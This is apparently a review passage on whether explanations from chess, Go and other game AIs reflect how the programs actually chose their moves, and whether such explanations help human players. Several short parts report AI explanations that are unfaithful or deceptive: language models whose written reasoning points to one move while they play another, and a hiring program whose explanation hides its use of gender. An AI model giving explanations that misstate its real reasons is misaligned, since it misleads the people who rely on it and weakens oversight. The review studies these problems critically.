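*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) calls a tool "inherently faithful" if it runs the program on an edited position and reports what the program decides. Such a report can't be wrong about that one decision, but it may not show why the decision changed. The paper recommends treating an edit as inconclusive if it changes several meaningful things at once, as edits in chess often do. For example, a rook on c8 guards c7 but may also put pressure on White's pawns along the c-column, so removing it could affect both.

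### What authors mean by "faithful"

Published work uses "faithful", or the related word "fidelity", for all three standards. Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinations on the Board*, call commentary unfaithful when it misdescribes the position. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) uses "fidelity" for how well a simpler model imitates a program's outputs. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, requires an explanation to match what the program computes. She points out that a rule based on race could closely imitate a program that predicts arrests from age and criminal history, because both are correlated with race in the data. The rule would still give a false account of how the program makes its predictions.

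Some authors combine standards of faithfulness. *TriEx* (2026), a study of language models that play games, counts a model's stated reasons as faithful when they agree with both the action taken and outside figures such as estimated chances of winning. An explanation could fail this test because it is wrong about the game, even if the model acted on that mistake.

A fourth meaning of "faithful" is that a model's written reasoning agrees with its final answer. Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) used this meaning in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, where they trained a small language model to play chess in two ways. One version learned to name the best move immediately, and the other learned to write out the best line, four to six plies long, with the resulting change in evaluation. Both then practised with rewards for correct answers and ended up about equally strong.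 The version trained on lines mostly gave reasoning that matched its moves. The version trained on single moves often reasoned towards one move and played another, although its moves still improved.

This test is better at exposing false explanations than at confirming true ones. If the reasoning points to one move and the model plays a better one, something other than the written reasoning must have produced the choice. Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that the model may be rationalising a move it has "already decided", but a model that did this would still get a perfect score if its reasons matched its moves.

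### Checking claims against the board

ACT-Eval, Hebbar and colleagues' method for measuring accuracy, uses the language model GPT-5.4 to split a comment into single claims, and each claim into details that it can check with more than fifteen chess tools. One claim was that moving the queen to e4 centralises it, attacks a bishop on b4 and prepares to enter Black's position along the e-column. The tools confirmed that the queen had moved to the centre, but showed that it didn't attack b4 and that a pawn on e5 blocked the column. Two of the three details were wrong, so the claim counted as incorrect.

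Hebbar and colleagues had six language models explain 325 moves to an imagined intermediate player. Four of the models did this both with and without chess tools, including Stockfish. For 125 of the moves, the researchers also had a list of ideas taken from expert commentary. The table gives percentages, first without tools and then with them.

| Language model | Details wrong | Whole claims correct | Expert ideas covered |
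| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0 → 9.2 | 53.9 → 59.4 | 44.6 → 44.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8 → 13.4 | 55.3 → 56.4 | 45.3 → 58.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.8 → 7.5 | 74.3 → 74.1 | 58.2 → 60.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.7 → 14.4 | 40.5 → 57.1 | 30.1 → 57.2 |

The other two models, smaller versions of Qwen3 without tools, got 44% and 56% of details wrong.

Hebbar and colleagues emphasise the drop in wrong details, but whole claims improved much less, except for DeepSeek's. A claim fails if any detail is wrong or if a stated link between details, such as cause and effect, doesn't hold. Even with tools, about 41% of GPT-5.4's claims failed. Players read whole claims, so the smaller improvement is probably closer to what they would notice.

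Tools made the largest difference to whether GPT-5.4 recognised a bad move. Of 265 moves that were clearly good or clearly bad, 41 were bad. Without tools, GPT-5.4 criticised 39 moves, but the paper's scores imply that only five of these were bad. With tools, it criticised 43, including all 41 bad ones, as expected given that Stockfish had supplied the verdict.

To check the method's own judgements, four players rated between 1800 and 2200 on Lichess judged 50 claims without seeing GPT-5.4's verdicts. They agreed with it 74.5% of the time on average, while pairs of players agreed with each other 73% to 91% of the time. Each player agreed with at least 83% of GPT-5.4's rejections, but with only 14% to 57% of its acceptances, depending on the player. The sample included only about 15 accepted claims, but the result suggests that the language models' comments contain more errors than the table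 shows.

The average agreement is also less impressive than it looks, because 70% of the sampled claims were ones GPT-5.4 had rejected. A checker that rejected everything would have agreed more often than GPT-5.4 did with any player who doubted most of the claims GPT-5.4 accepted. A comparison on 29 claims that all four players confidently called wrong is more convincing. GPT-5.4 missed 21% of these errors with its tools and 48% without them.

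ACT-Eval is still better than having a language model grade a comment as a whole. Hebbar and colleagues found 264 comments in which at least half the details were wrong. Kim and colleagues' automatic grader, which is given reference comments and engine analysis, gave 40% of these at least four out of five for relevance. This is a reason for caution about any score for chess prose that comes only from a language model, including GPT-5.6 Sol's scores for QUEEN.

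*GameCommBench* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers chess, Go, football, basketball and the video game League of Legends. It divides analytical comments into statements and the logical links between them. Its "analytical faithfulness" score is the share of these statements and links that the state of the game supports, so it measures accuracy. Six language models averaged 0.25, against 0.78 for human commentators, but the models had little or no time to reason before answering. When the researchers let Gemini reason for as long as it could on a sample of chess and Go positions, its score rose from 0.21 to 0.53. The absolute scores are uncertain because the automatic check of the links agreed with people only 81% of the time.

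Neither of these tests measures process faithfulness, because the language models comment on other players' moves rather than on their own decisions.

### Guessing the move from the explanation

Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, studied language models that explain their own moves. She gave them 200 endgame puzzles from Lichess and asked for a move in each, along with a brief explanation, a calculation or a lesson. She then masked the moves in the explanations and asked a second model to guess the move from the masked text and the position. If an explanation contains the reason for a particular move, a reader should be able to work out which move it is.

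In the main test, GPT-4.1-mini wrote the explanations and then guessed the moves from the masked text. It recovered the move it had originally chosen in 38% to 40% of cases, depending on the style of explanation, and the correct solution in only 6% to 9%. In one example, it guessed its original move, e5 to e6, when the solution was d5 to e4. The explanations therefore seem to point to the chosen move much more than to the correct one.

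However, GPT-4.1-mini might have made the same choice again from the position alone, and Parfenova doesn't report that comparison for that model. She does report it for two other models on 50 of the puzzles, and the table shows how often they guessed GPT-4.1-mini's move.

| What the guessing model received | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-32B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Position only | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Masked explanation only | 0% | 0% |
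| Position and masked explanation | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| Position and an explanation from another puzzle | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Position and unmasked explanation | 68.0% | 73.7% |

The masked explanations improved the guesses so little that the difference could be due to chance. Most of the information about the move was in its name. Some of the low scores also reflect poor formatting, since the models often gave no readable move.

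In another experiment, Parfenova had a model rank every legal move in 50 positions, with or without an explanation. After a brief explanation from a different puzzle, the correct solution appeared among the top three moves in 26% of positions, down from 42% with no explanation. With swapped calculations, that share fell from 40% to 22%. The puzzle's own explanation, heavily masked, made no reliable difference. Irrelevant chess prose can evidently change how a model ranks moves. But the model that ranked the moves had not written the explanations, so the experiment doesn't show that GPT-4.1-mini's reasons influenced its own choice.

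Familiar chess terms in an explanation didn't guarantee a good move either. In pawn endings, the guessing model identified the chosen move 55% of the time when the explanation mentioned an expected idea, such as promotion or the opposition, and 26% of the time when it didn't. Moves were correct 14% of the time with such an idea and 11% without. In rook endings, moves were correct slightly less often when the explanation included a suitable term.

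Parfenova concludes that the explanations provide only limited evidence of faithful reasoning. This seems right, though low scores after masking don't prove that an explanation is unfaithful, because masking can remove the reason along with the answer. For the forced mate, an ideal explanation would consist of the moves 1.Qd8+ Rxd8 2.Rxd8, and masking would remove almost all of it. Parfenova acknowledges this problem and also the opposite one, that masking can leave hints of the answer behind. In a check of 60 explanations, 57% still contained such hints after the normal masking, such as references to promotion.

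A high score wouldn't prove faithfulness either, because a description can identify a move without giving the reason for it, which is why she calls the test a "behavioral proxy." *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) describes a similar weakness in a test that checks whether an explanation mentions the words that changed a model's answer. An explanation that repeats the entire input gets a perfect score. Similarly, a chess explanation that listed every piece on the board would always include the piece that mattered.

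GPT-4.1-mini is also a weak chess player. It solved fewer than 10% of the puzzles, and between 42% and 59% of its answers were legal moves. A stronger system such as QUEEN might give reasons more closely tied to its moves, but nobody has run this test on it.

### A false reason can be the real one

The study of LoGos found that it often explains good Go moves poorly. Chen, Deng and Paullada (2026), in *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente*, tested whether its use of Go terms matches its judgement of moves. A move puts a group of stones in atari if it leaves the group with one liberty, so that the opponent threatens to capture it on the next turn. An atari is often sente, meaning that it forces a reply, but a player may ignore it if the stones are worth less than a move elsewhere.

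Chen and colleagues built 1,000 pairs of positions that differ in the placement of one stone. In the first position of each pair, move A is an atari and about as good as move B. In the second, the group that A attacks has an extra liberty, so A is no longer an atari and is much worse than B. On average, KataGo gave A a 48% chance of winning in the first position and 5% in the second.

A small version of LoGos, trained further on Go terms and winning chances, called move A an atari in both positions in 58% of pairs and labelled both positions correctly in only 15%. Its preference for A also depended closely on the label. In the second positions, where A is never an atari, it preferred A to B in 91% of cases when it had labelled A an atari and in 50% when it hadn't. In 500 other positions, where A is an atari that the opponent can safely ignore, it preferred A in 73% of cases with the label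 and 26% without it.

The number of cases is much smaller than the number of positions because Chen and colleagues counted a preference only when LoGos gave one move more than a 50% chance of winning and the other less, which happened about one time in ten. Their percentages imply that the 50% figure comes from 22 positions, the 73% figure from 26, and the 26% figure from 19.

An inaccurate explanation from LoGos could still be faithful to the process that produced its decision. If LoGos recommended A "because it puts the group in atari" in a position where it doesn't, the claim would be false about the board but could still be the true cause of the recommendation, just as a player may have moved a rook to stop a threat that didn't exist. A programmer who wants to correct LoGos would learn more from that false reason than from an accurate comment that another program added later.

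Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the label causes the preference. LoGos may apply the label to moves it already favours, or a group with few liberties may trigger both the label and the preference. A researcher could test this by changing the label inside LoGos and seeing whether the preference changes.

### Must an explanation made afterwards be wrong?

Rudin argues from three premises that no separate explanation of an opaque program can be faithful to it.

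1. The explanation is a separate model, which didn't make the decision.
2. If it were completely faithful to what the program computes, it would be equal to the program.
3. People need the explanation because they can't follow the program itself.
4. Any explanation they can follow is therefore different from the program, and must be wrong somewhere.

The first premise holds for BinProp and for commentary by a language model that receives only the move. But faithfulness depends on where an explanation gets its information, and an explanation that comes after a decision can still use what produced it. For example, QBKG bases its comparison of two backgammon moves on the same kind of evaluation that BKG uses to choose between them.

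The second premise is true only because of the word "completely". An explanation can leave out most of a computation without being wrong about any of it. In the forced mate, "Black's own pawns shut in the king" leaves out every position that Stockfish examined. Stockfish can also find the mate without using the concept of a shut-in king, since it only has to detect that Black is in check with no legal moves. But the explanation is still true of the search, because Black had no legal moves as a result of where the pawns stood. If the pawn had been on h6, the search would have found an escape.

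A high-level summary of how a program reached a decision can be true if the factors it mentions played a part in the program's internal process and changing them would change the decision in the way the summary implies. This is difficult to establish for many programs, but possible in principle.

Rudin is right that leaving things out can be dangerous. *Deceptive AI Explanations* (2020) measures separately whether a reader can derive the decision from an explanation and whether the explanation is faithful. For example, a hiring program might use an applicant's gender but give an explanation that mentions only qualifications. The reader could still derive the program's decision from that explanation. The comment about the knight's fine square on d5 has the same fault if the program chose the move because of the fork. A summary misleads if it leaves out the position that determined the choice,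 though it can safely omit the thousands that had no effect on it.

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) give a different reply in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*. They accept that these explanations only approximate a program's reasoning, but argue that they can still be valuable. Human experts also give explanations that don't match how they reached their judgements, and people rely on those explanations. They also cite the philosopher Andrés Páez, who points out that scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false. This is a good defence of a chess coach, whose pupils want to understand the position. It doesn't help someone who wants to know why the program chose its move, because it gives up the claim to process faithfulness.

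The critics whom Hatherley and colleagues discuss also cite evidence that some explanations don't depend on how the program makes its decision. In one study, explanation methods produced intuitively reassuring results even for untrained networks. Researchers could repeat this check on a chess program by replacing its trained network with a random one. If the explanation of a given move stays the same, it can't depend on what the trained network learned.

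A summary of a network's reasoning is harder to confirm than a summary of a search, because a probe isn't enough and a researcher has to interfere with the network. Systems that write before they answer allow a simpler experiment. QUEEN describes the position in general terms before it names 13.Qc2, so a researcher could edit that description and let QUEEN continue from the edited text. If the move never changed, the description probably played no part in the choice. A changed move would be evidence that QUEEN used the content of the description only if the edit favoured the new move, since Parfenova's swapped explanations show that irrelevant text can also change a model's preferences.

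## Do explanations help people?

Even if a test showed that QUEEN's description of a position influenced its choice of move, we would still need an experiment with people to find out whether knowing this helps readers play better.

### Four outcomes

Studies of explanations measure at least four outcomes, and success on one is weak evidence of success on another.

- Preference: people like an explanation or find it convincing, as Press and Golubev's titled players did slightly more often with BinProp's.
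- Prediction: people can tell what the program will do next.
- Assisted play: people find better moves while the explanation is in front of them, as in the puzzle study with saliency maps.
- Unassisted play: people find better moves in new positions after the explanation is gone, as the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions may have done.

A player told to "Play 1.Qd8+" gets a perfect score on the forced-mate puzzle but learns nothing. The explanation "Black's own pawns shut in the king" may help the player in the next game, but a beginner given only this explanation could still miss the queen move.

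Preference is the easiest of the four to measure and the least informative. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) taught online workers two chess tactics, forks and pins, with up to ten practice puzzles and five test puzzles. When a worker made a mistake in practice, the program showed the right move. One group also got informative explanations, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." Another got empty ones, such as "This move is the most advantageous," which the workers already knew because the program had just recommended the move. A third group got no explanations. They conclude that most explanations raise satisfaction whatever their quality. If so, almost any new method will look good in a survey that compares it with no explanation. Comparing it with an empty explanation would be fairer.

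### From faithful to useful

The hope that faithful explanations will help people rests on three premises.

1. The explanation contains the real reasons for the program's choice.
2. The reader can grasp those reasons.
3. The reader can act on them without the engine's search.

If all three premises hold, the reader should play better, or at least predict the program better. The first follows from process faithfulness, as long as the explanation doesn't leave out the reason that mattered. The other two are about people, and they can fail even if the explanation is perfect.

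The first premise clearly held in an experiment at Oregon State University. For *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) built a small strategy game in which an agent must attack one of the four quarters of a map each turn. The agent estimates six kinds of future reward for each attack, such as points for destroying an enemy fort or a penalty for damage to a friendly one, and picks the attack with the highest total. If one attack is worth +120 for damage to the enemy and −40 for damage to friends, and another is worth +60 and 0, the agent chooses the first, by 80 to 60. Bars on the screen can show all these parts. Because the agent doesn't search, the bars include everything it compares, though they don't show how its networks arrived at each number.

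In the experiment, 124 people with no training in AI followed the agent through 14 decisions. One group saw only the game, one also saw the reward bars, one saw the game with saliency maps, and one saw the game with both. Participants predicted each decision before seeing its explanation, so an explanation could only help with later predictions. At the end, they described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored their descriptions.

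The people who saw both kinds of explanation described the agent significantly better than those who saw only the game. Neither kind alone produced a significant improvement. The gain is a little less impressive than it sounds, because participants got credit for writing that the agent maximises its score, which the bars almost show directly. Of the 46 people who mentioned this, 36 had seen the bars.

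No group's predictions improved over the 14 decisions. When the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, no group did better than random guessing. At three other decisions, the people with both explanations did worst and those with none did best. At one of these, a participant without explanations correctly guessed that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while some of the people with both explanations tried to consider everything they had seen. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

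Anderson and colleagues point out that averaging over such different decisions can hide real effects. On one decision that 77% of people got wrong, about two-thirds of those who got it right had seen the bars. It is also unsurprising that people can describe an agent without being able to predict it. Anyone who has read a description of minimax can explain roughly how Stockfish works, but very few people can predict its next move.

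The bars were more helpful for finding a fault. The agent's estimates included large penalties for attacking its own side, although it never did so when it had another option. The penalties were left over from training, when the agent sometimes moved at random. Only eight people noticed the problem, and all eight had seen the bars. Help in finding such faults could be more useful to a programmer than a small gain in prediction.

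### Three days of endgames

Das and Chernova (2020), in *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance*, measured unassisted play, the outcome that matters most to a student. Their program picks the terms in Stockfish's hand-written evaluation that count most for a move and turns them into sentences. An extended version adds three facts that the evaluation doesn't contain: whether the move captures a piece, gives check, or leads to checkmate within a few moves. It ranks these above the evaluation's terms.

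Sixty people who knew the rules of chess but weren't experts played on three consecutive days. Each day they played nine endgames as White against Stockfish, all winnable in fewer than five moves. Help was available only in the middle three. One group got no help even then, a second saw the best move highlighted, and the other two saw the highlighted move with either the plain or the extended rationales. The table shows which differences in the games without help were statistically significant, and whether the players thought they had improved more.

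| Comparison | More points won | Better moves | Greater belief in own improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain rationales against no help | No | No | Days 1 and 2 |
| Plain rationales against highlighted moves | No | No | No |
| Extended rationales against no help | Yes | Yes | All three days |
| Extended rationales against highlighted moves | Yes | No | All three days |
| Extended against plain rationales | No | No | Days 2 and 3 |

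The highlighted moves alone had no measurable effect, although players saw about 18 of them a day. Using an engine only to find the best move may therefore not help people.

The extended rationales didn't do significantly better than the plain ones, so the experiment doesn't show that the three added facts made the difference. It also doesn't show that the engine's own reasons are useless. With about 15 players in each group, it could easily have missed a real benefit from the plain rationales, or a real difference between the two kinds. The groups differed more clearly in their opinions than in their results. From the second day, players with extended rationales were more confident that they had improved than players with plain ones.

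Das and Chernova describe the three facts as outside knowledge that supplements the engine, but the extended rationales were probably more faithful to Stockfish's decisions in these positions, so this isn't a case of faithful explanations failing either. When White can force checkmate in a few moves, Stockfish most likely recommends a move because its search has found the mate. A sentence about White's mobility describes a real term of the evaluation but leaves out the reason for the choice, like the comment on the quiet rook move that left out the trapped queen. "This leads to checkmate" is closer to the real cause. The extended rationales were also easy to act on, since a player can check a mate in two at the board.

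### True rules that made players worse

An explanation can be entirely correct and still make people perform worse. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) take up Michie's idea that the best kind of learning program would also teach people what it had learned, and should be judged by how well those people then perform. They define the effect of an explanation as the accuracy of people who study it minus the accuracy of people who learn without it, and call the explanation harmful if the difference is negative.

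Their program learned to win at noughts and crosses and output its strategy as rules about pairs. A pair is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. To win in two moves, a player should make two pairs while the opponent has none, because the opponent can block only one of them. To win in three, the player should first make one pair, which the opponent has to block, choosing a square that lets the next move make two pairs.

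In three trials with university students, schoolchildren and online workers, the explanations had no consistent effect. Many of the adults already played well, and the children had trouble taking in so much information. Ai and colleagues therefore disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game. Players take turns to claim territories, and the first to hold a whole island or three territories with the same resource wins. Every position matches one in noughts and crosses, but the board looks completely different.

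Online workers chose moves in 15 positions, studied nine examples, and then chose moves in rotated and mirrored versions of the first 15. Everyone learned the right answers to the examples, but only one group also saw words and pictures showing how the program's rules applied to them. The main comparison covers 58 people, 29 in each group, whose first scores were neither very high nor very low. The explanations made no difference for wins in one move and helped for wins in two moves (p = 0.028). For wins in three moves, performance fell after people studied the explanations (p = 0.005).

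Ai and colleagues explain this pattern with a "cognitive window", which has two limits. An explanation can do harm if it is too complex for people to learn, and it can't help if applying it takes as much effort as solving the problem directly. The rule for winning in one move is to make the winning move, which saves no effort. The rule for two moves spares the player from checking the opponent's replies. The rule for three moves has seven parts written out in full, but people's descriptions of their own strategies suggested they could manage two to four. Some players probably remembered only part of it. A chess player could similarly lose a queen by remembering that a queen sacrifice works against a weakened king but forgetting that it needs Black's pawn on h6.

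The window limits Michie's demand to a program's explanations, which makes it easier to meet. But Ai and colleagues estimated the limit of two to four parts from the same experiment it is supposed to explain, so the limit needs to be tested on a different game. The evidence of harm is also stronger than the evidence of benefit. The result for two-move wins would no longer be significant after a standard correction for testing three kinds of position. A second sample was far too small to settle the matter, with only nine students in the main comparison, two of whom received no explanations.

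### Following an engine's plan

A player may understand an explanation and still not know what to do when the opponent makes an unexpected move. Cui and colleagues designed their study of written strategies around this problem. For each puzzle, Stockfish 16 supplies the best first move, the opponent's three best replies, an answer to each reply, and so on until the puzzle ends. These moves form a tree, which has seven moves for a puzzle three plies long. A language model then turns the tree into a short text.

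Cui and colleagues test the text by looking at how a player answers each of the opponent's replies, continuing with the reply the player handled worst, and repeating. The score is the player's winning chance at the end, according to the Lichess formula. A player who has only memorised the main line will do badly if the opponent has a decent alternative.

Thirty university students each worked through 30 puzzles from a children's book on chess tactics. Ten puzzles had no text, ten had the book's solution, and ten had a text written by o3, an OpenAI language model. The researchers rotated the puzzles among the three conditions, and the texts stayed on the screen throughout. Perfect play would have scored 0.722. The first number in each cell is the score against up to three replies, and the second is the score on the main line alone. The rows by rating cover the 25 students who reported a Chess.com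 rating.

| Player | No text | Book's text | o3's text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All students | 0.437 / 0.452 | 0.531 / 0.573 | 0.513 / 0.604 |
| Rated up to 800 | 0.396 / 0.415 | 0.494 / 0.528 | 0.453 / 0.556 |
| Rated 801 to 1300 | 0.457 / 0.459 | 0.558 / 0.584 | 0.550 / 0.641 |
| Rated 1301 to 2000 | 0.553 / 0.569 | 0.622 / 0.663 | 0.581 / 0.657 |
| o3 as the player | 0.387 / 0.480 | 0.588 / 0.646 | 0.619 / 0.722 |

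Both texts helped. Against three replies, the book's text closed about a third of the gap between unaided and perfect play, and o3's closed slightly more than a quarter. On the main line, o3's text helped more, closing 56% of the gap compared with 45% for the book's.

Differences between the texts could explain the reversal. For one puzzle, the book explains in a sentence that White gives up the queen temporarily because a knight fork wins it back, while the text by o3 lists what to play against several replies. A student might recognise the fork in an unexpected position, but a list of moves is easiest to follow when the opponent plays the first reply listed. The reversal may also be due to chance. Cui and colleagues report no significance tests, and if their published spreads describe differences between students, the two texts differ by only about half a standard error against three replies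 and one standard error on the main line. On the same assumption, the gains over having no text are all more than two standard errors.

The main-line scores are also a good test of the second premise. When given its own text, o3 played the main line perfectly, so the text must have contained every move a player needed. Students who read the same text scored 0.604, missing 44% of the possible gain. Some may have struggled with chess notation or been confused by mistakes in the text, such as a knight being called "the d-pawn".

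Cui and colleagues compared more kinds of help on 100 Lichess puzzles, with o3 and a weaker language model, gpt-oss-120b, as the players. The keywords in this table are Lichess's labels for the ideas in each puzzle, such as "fork".

| Help given | o3 | gpt-oss-120b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.622 | 0.195 |
| Keywords | 0.611 | 0.320 |
| Text that o3 wrote from the keywords | 0.648 | 0.475 |
| Text that o3 wrote from the tree of moves | 0.813 | 0.580 |
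| The tree itself | 0.851 | 0.602 |
| Perfect play | 0.877 | 0.877 |

Keywords alone didn't help o3, and they helped the weaker model much less than the tree did. The text that o3 wrote from the keywords helped the weaker model more, partly because o3 added moves of its own. But text written from keywords can be wrong. For one puzzle, both models wrote that Black should capture with the queen, when the only legal capture was with the king.

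These results are discouraging for explanations that only name concepts. A player who learns that a position contains a fork still has to find it, so the third premise fails. More detail helps only if the player can use it. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) argues that the sequences of moves engines recommend are often beyond the cognitive limits of most players. The language models had a similar problem. When gpt-oss-120b revised its texts to make them more complete, they became much longer and often wrong, and o3's score with them fell from 0.795 to 0.678.

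In a smaller test on xiangqi, or Chinese chess, o3 scored 0.083 without help and 0.453 with the tree, while perfect play would have scored 0.651. The tree showed what to play against the engine's top replies, but o3 still fell short of perfect play, so it seems to have treated the engine's moves as suggestions and relied partly on its own weak judgement. A person who doesn't understand a recommendation might do the same.

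All these scores measure how well people play with help. Since the texts name the winning moves, higher scores mainly show that people can follow instructions, as in the puzzle study with saliency maps. To find out whether the students learned anything, a researcher could give them new puzzles with the same tactics and no text. Students might do better on those puzzles after reading the book's one-sentence explanations than after reading o3's lists of moves.

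### What expert commentators explain

Professional commentators also have to decide how much to explain, and have only seconds to do it. In a second project at Oregon State, Penney, Dodge and colleagues studied commentary on StarCraft II, a video game in which both players gather resources, build armies and fight at the same time (*The Shoutcasters, the Game Enthusiasts, and the AI*, 2021). They took ten professional games with 16 commentators, removed the jokes, and sorted the remaining 1,024 explanations by the question or questions each one answered.

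| Question answered | Explanations | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What is happening? | 595 | 58% |
| What could happen? | 376 | 37% |
| How should one play? | 233 | 23% |
| Was that a good action? | 112 | 11% |
| Why did the player do that? | 27 | 3% |
| Why didn't the player do something else? | 6 | 0.6% |

Earlier research by Lim and Dey found that people most wanted AI systems to answer the question "why", yet the commentators rarely answered it. Penney and colleagues attribute this mainly to lack of time, since a commentator giving a reason has to connect the present with something earlier or later while the game continues. Instead, commentators often describe what is happening and add what may come next. One said that soldiers were advancing on a player's workers and that the player needed some units there. A viewer who knows the game can work out from this why the player then sends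 them.

The same approach might suit live chess, but the counts don't show that it teaches well. Commentators also have to entertain, and a student who can pause the game has time to hear the reason for a move. Penney and colleagues found that even very experienced people had difficulty understanding and judging some of the unconventional behaviour of AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that beat professionals at StarCraft II.

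### Reasons that are not the engine's

The book solutions in Cui and colleagues' study helped the students, even though the book came out in 2003 and so can't describe how Stockfish 16 chooses a move. An explanation can therefore be useful without describing how the engine made its choice, at least if it is accurate and the reader can follow it. Go professionals improved without being given reasons in words, although *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) found that watching AlphaGo play was not enough. Advice that conflicts with perfect play can also help, such as the textbook rule about keeping the king beside the rook.

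Explanations like these do harm when people mistake them for accounts of how the program works. Penney and colleagues showed ten pairs of students a replay of a game between two human professionals and told them that one of the players was an AI. The students believed it and explained that person's play as if it were a program's. One said the supposed AI was good at spreading its territory and reasoned that "because he is an AI he does it well".

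A chess player could make a similar mistake with the comment that the knight has a fine central square on d5. If the engine really moved the knight there to threaten a fork, it may exchange the knight as soon as the threat is gone. A player who expected the knight to stay might lose confidence in a good move, or invent another reason for it.

Explanations can also affect trust for the wrong reasons. Shymanski and colleagues cite a small study by Eiband and colleagues of a nutrition-advice app, in which empty explanations raised people's trust about as much as real ones. They also cite Nourani and colleagues, who found that explanations that went against people's expectations could make a program seem less accurate. People may therefore trust a false explanation that fits their expectations more than a true one that doesn't. This does little damage when the moves come from Stockfish, which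 is nearly always right, but it is more serious with a language model that gives good and bad moves in the same confident prose.

People may also come to depend on the help. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomised experiments with 1,222 people on mathematics and reading. AI assistance improved their results at first, but once it was removed, their performance dropped sharply and they became less persistent. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked an AI for help with logic puzzles also did worse afterwards, though some may have asked because they were already finding the puzzles hard. The same complication arises in chess, because players on Lichess choose whether to request Stockfish's feedback. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) examines that choice in more than a million games.

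Neither of the two studies of AI assistance tested explanations of moves. In Das and Chernova's study, players given extended rationales did better than the others in games without help. The results may differ because of how much thinking the help leaves to the person. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* interprets its own results this way. Shymanski and colleagues' program made people choose a move before it showed them the right one, and a chess tutor could easily do the same.
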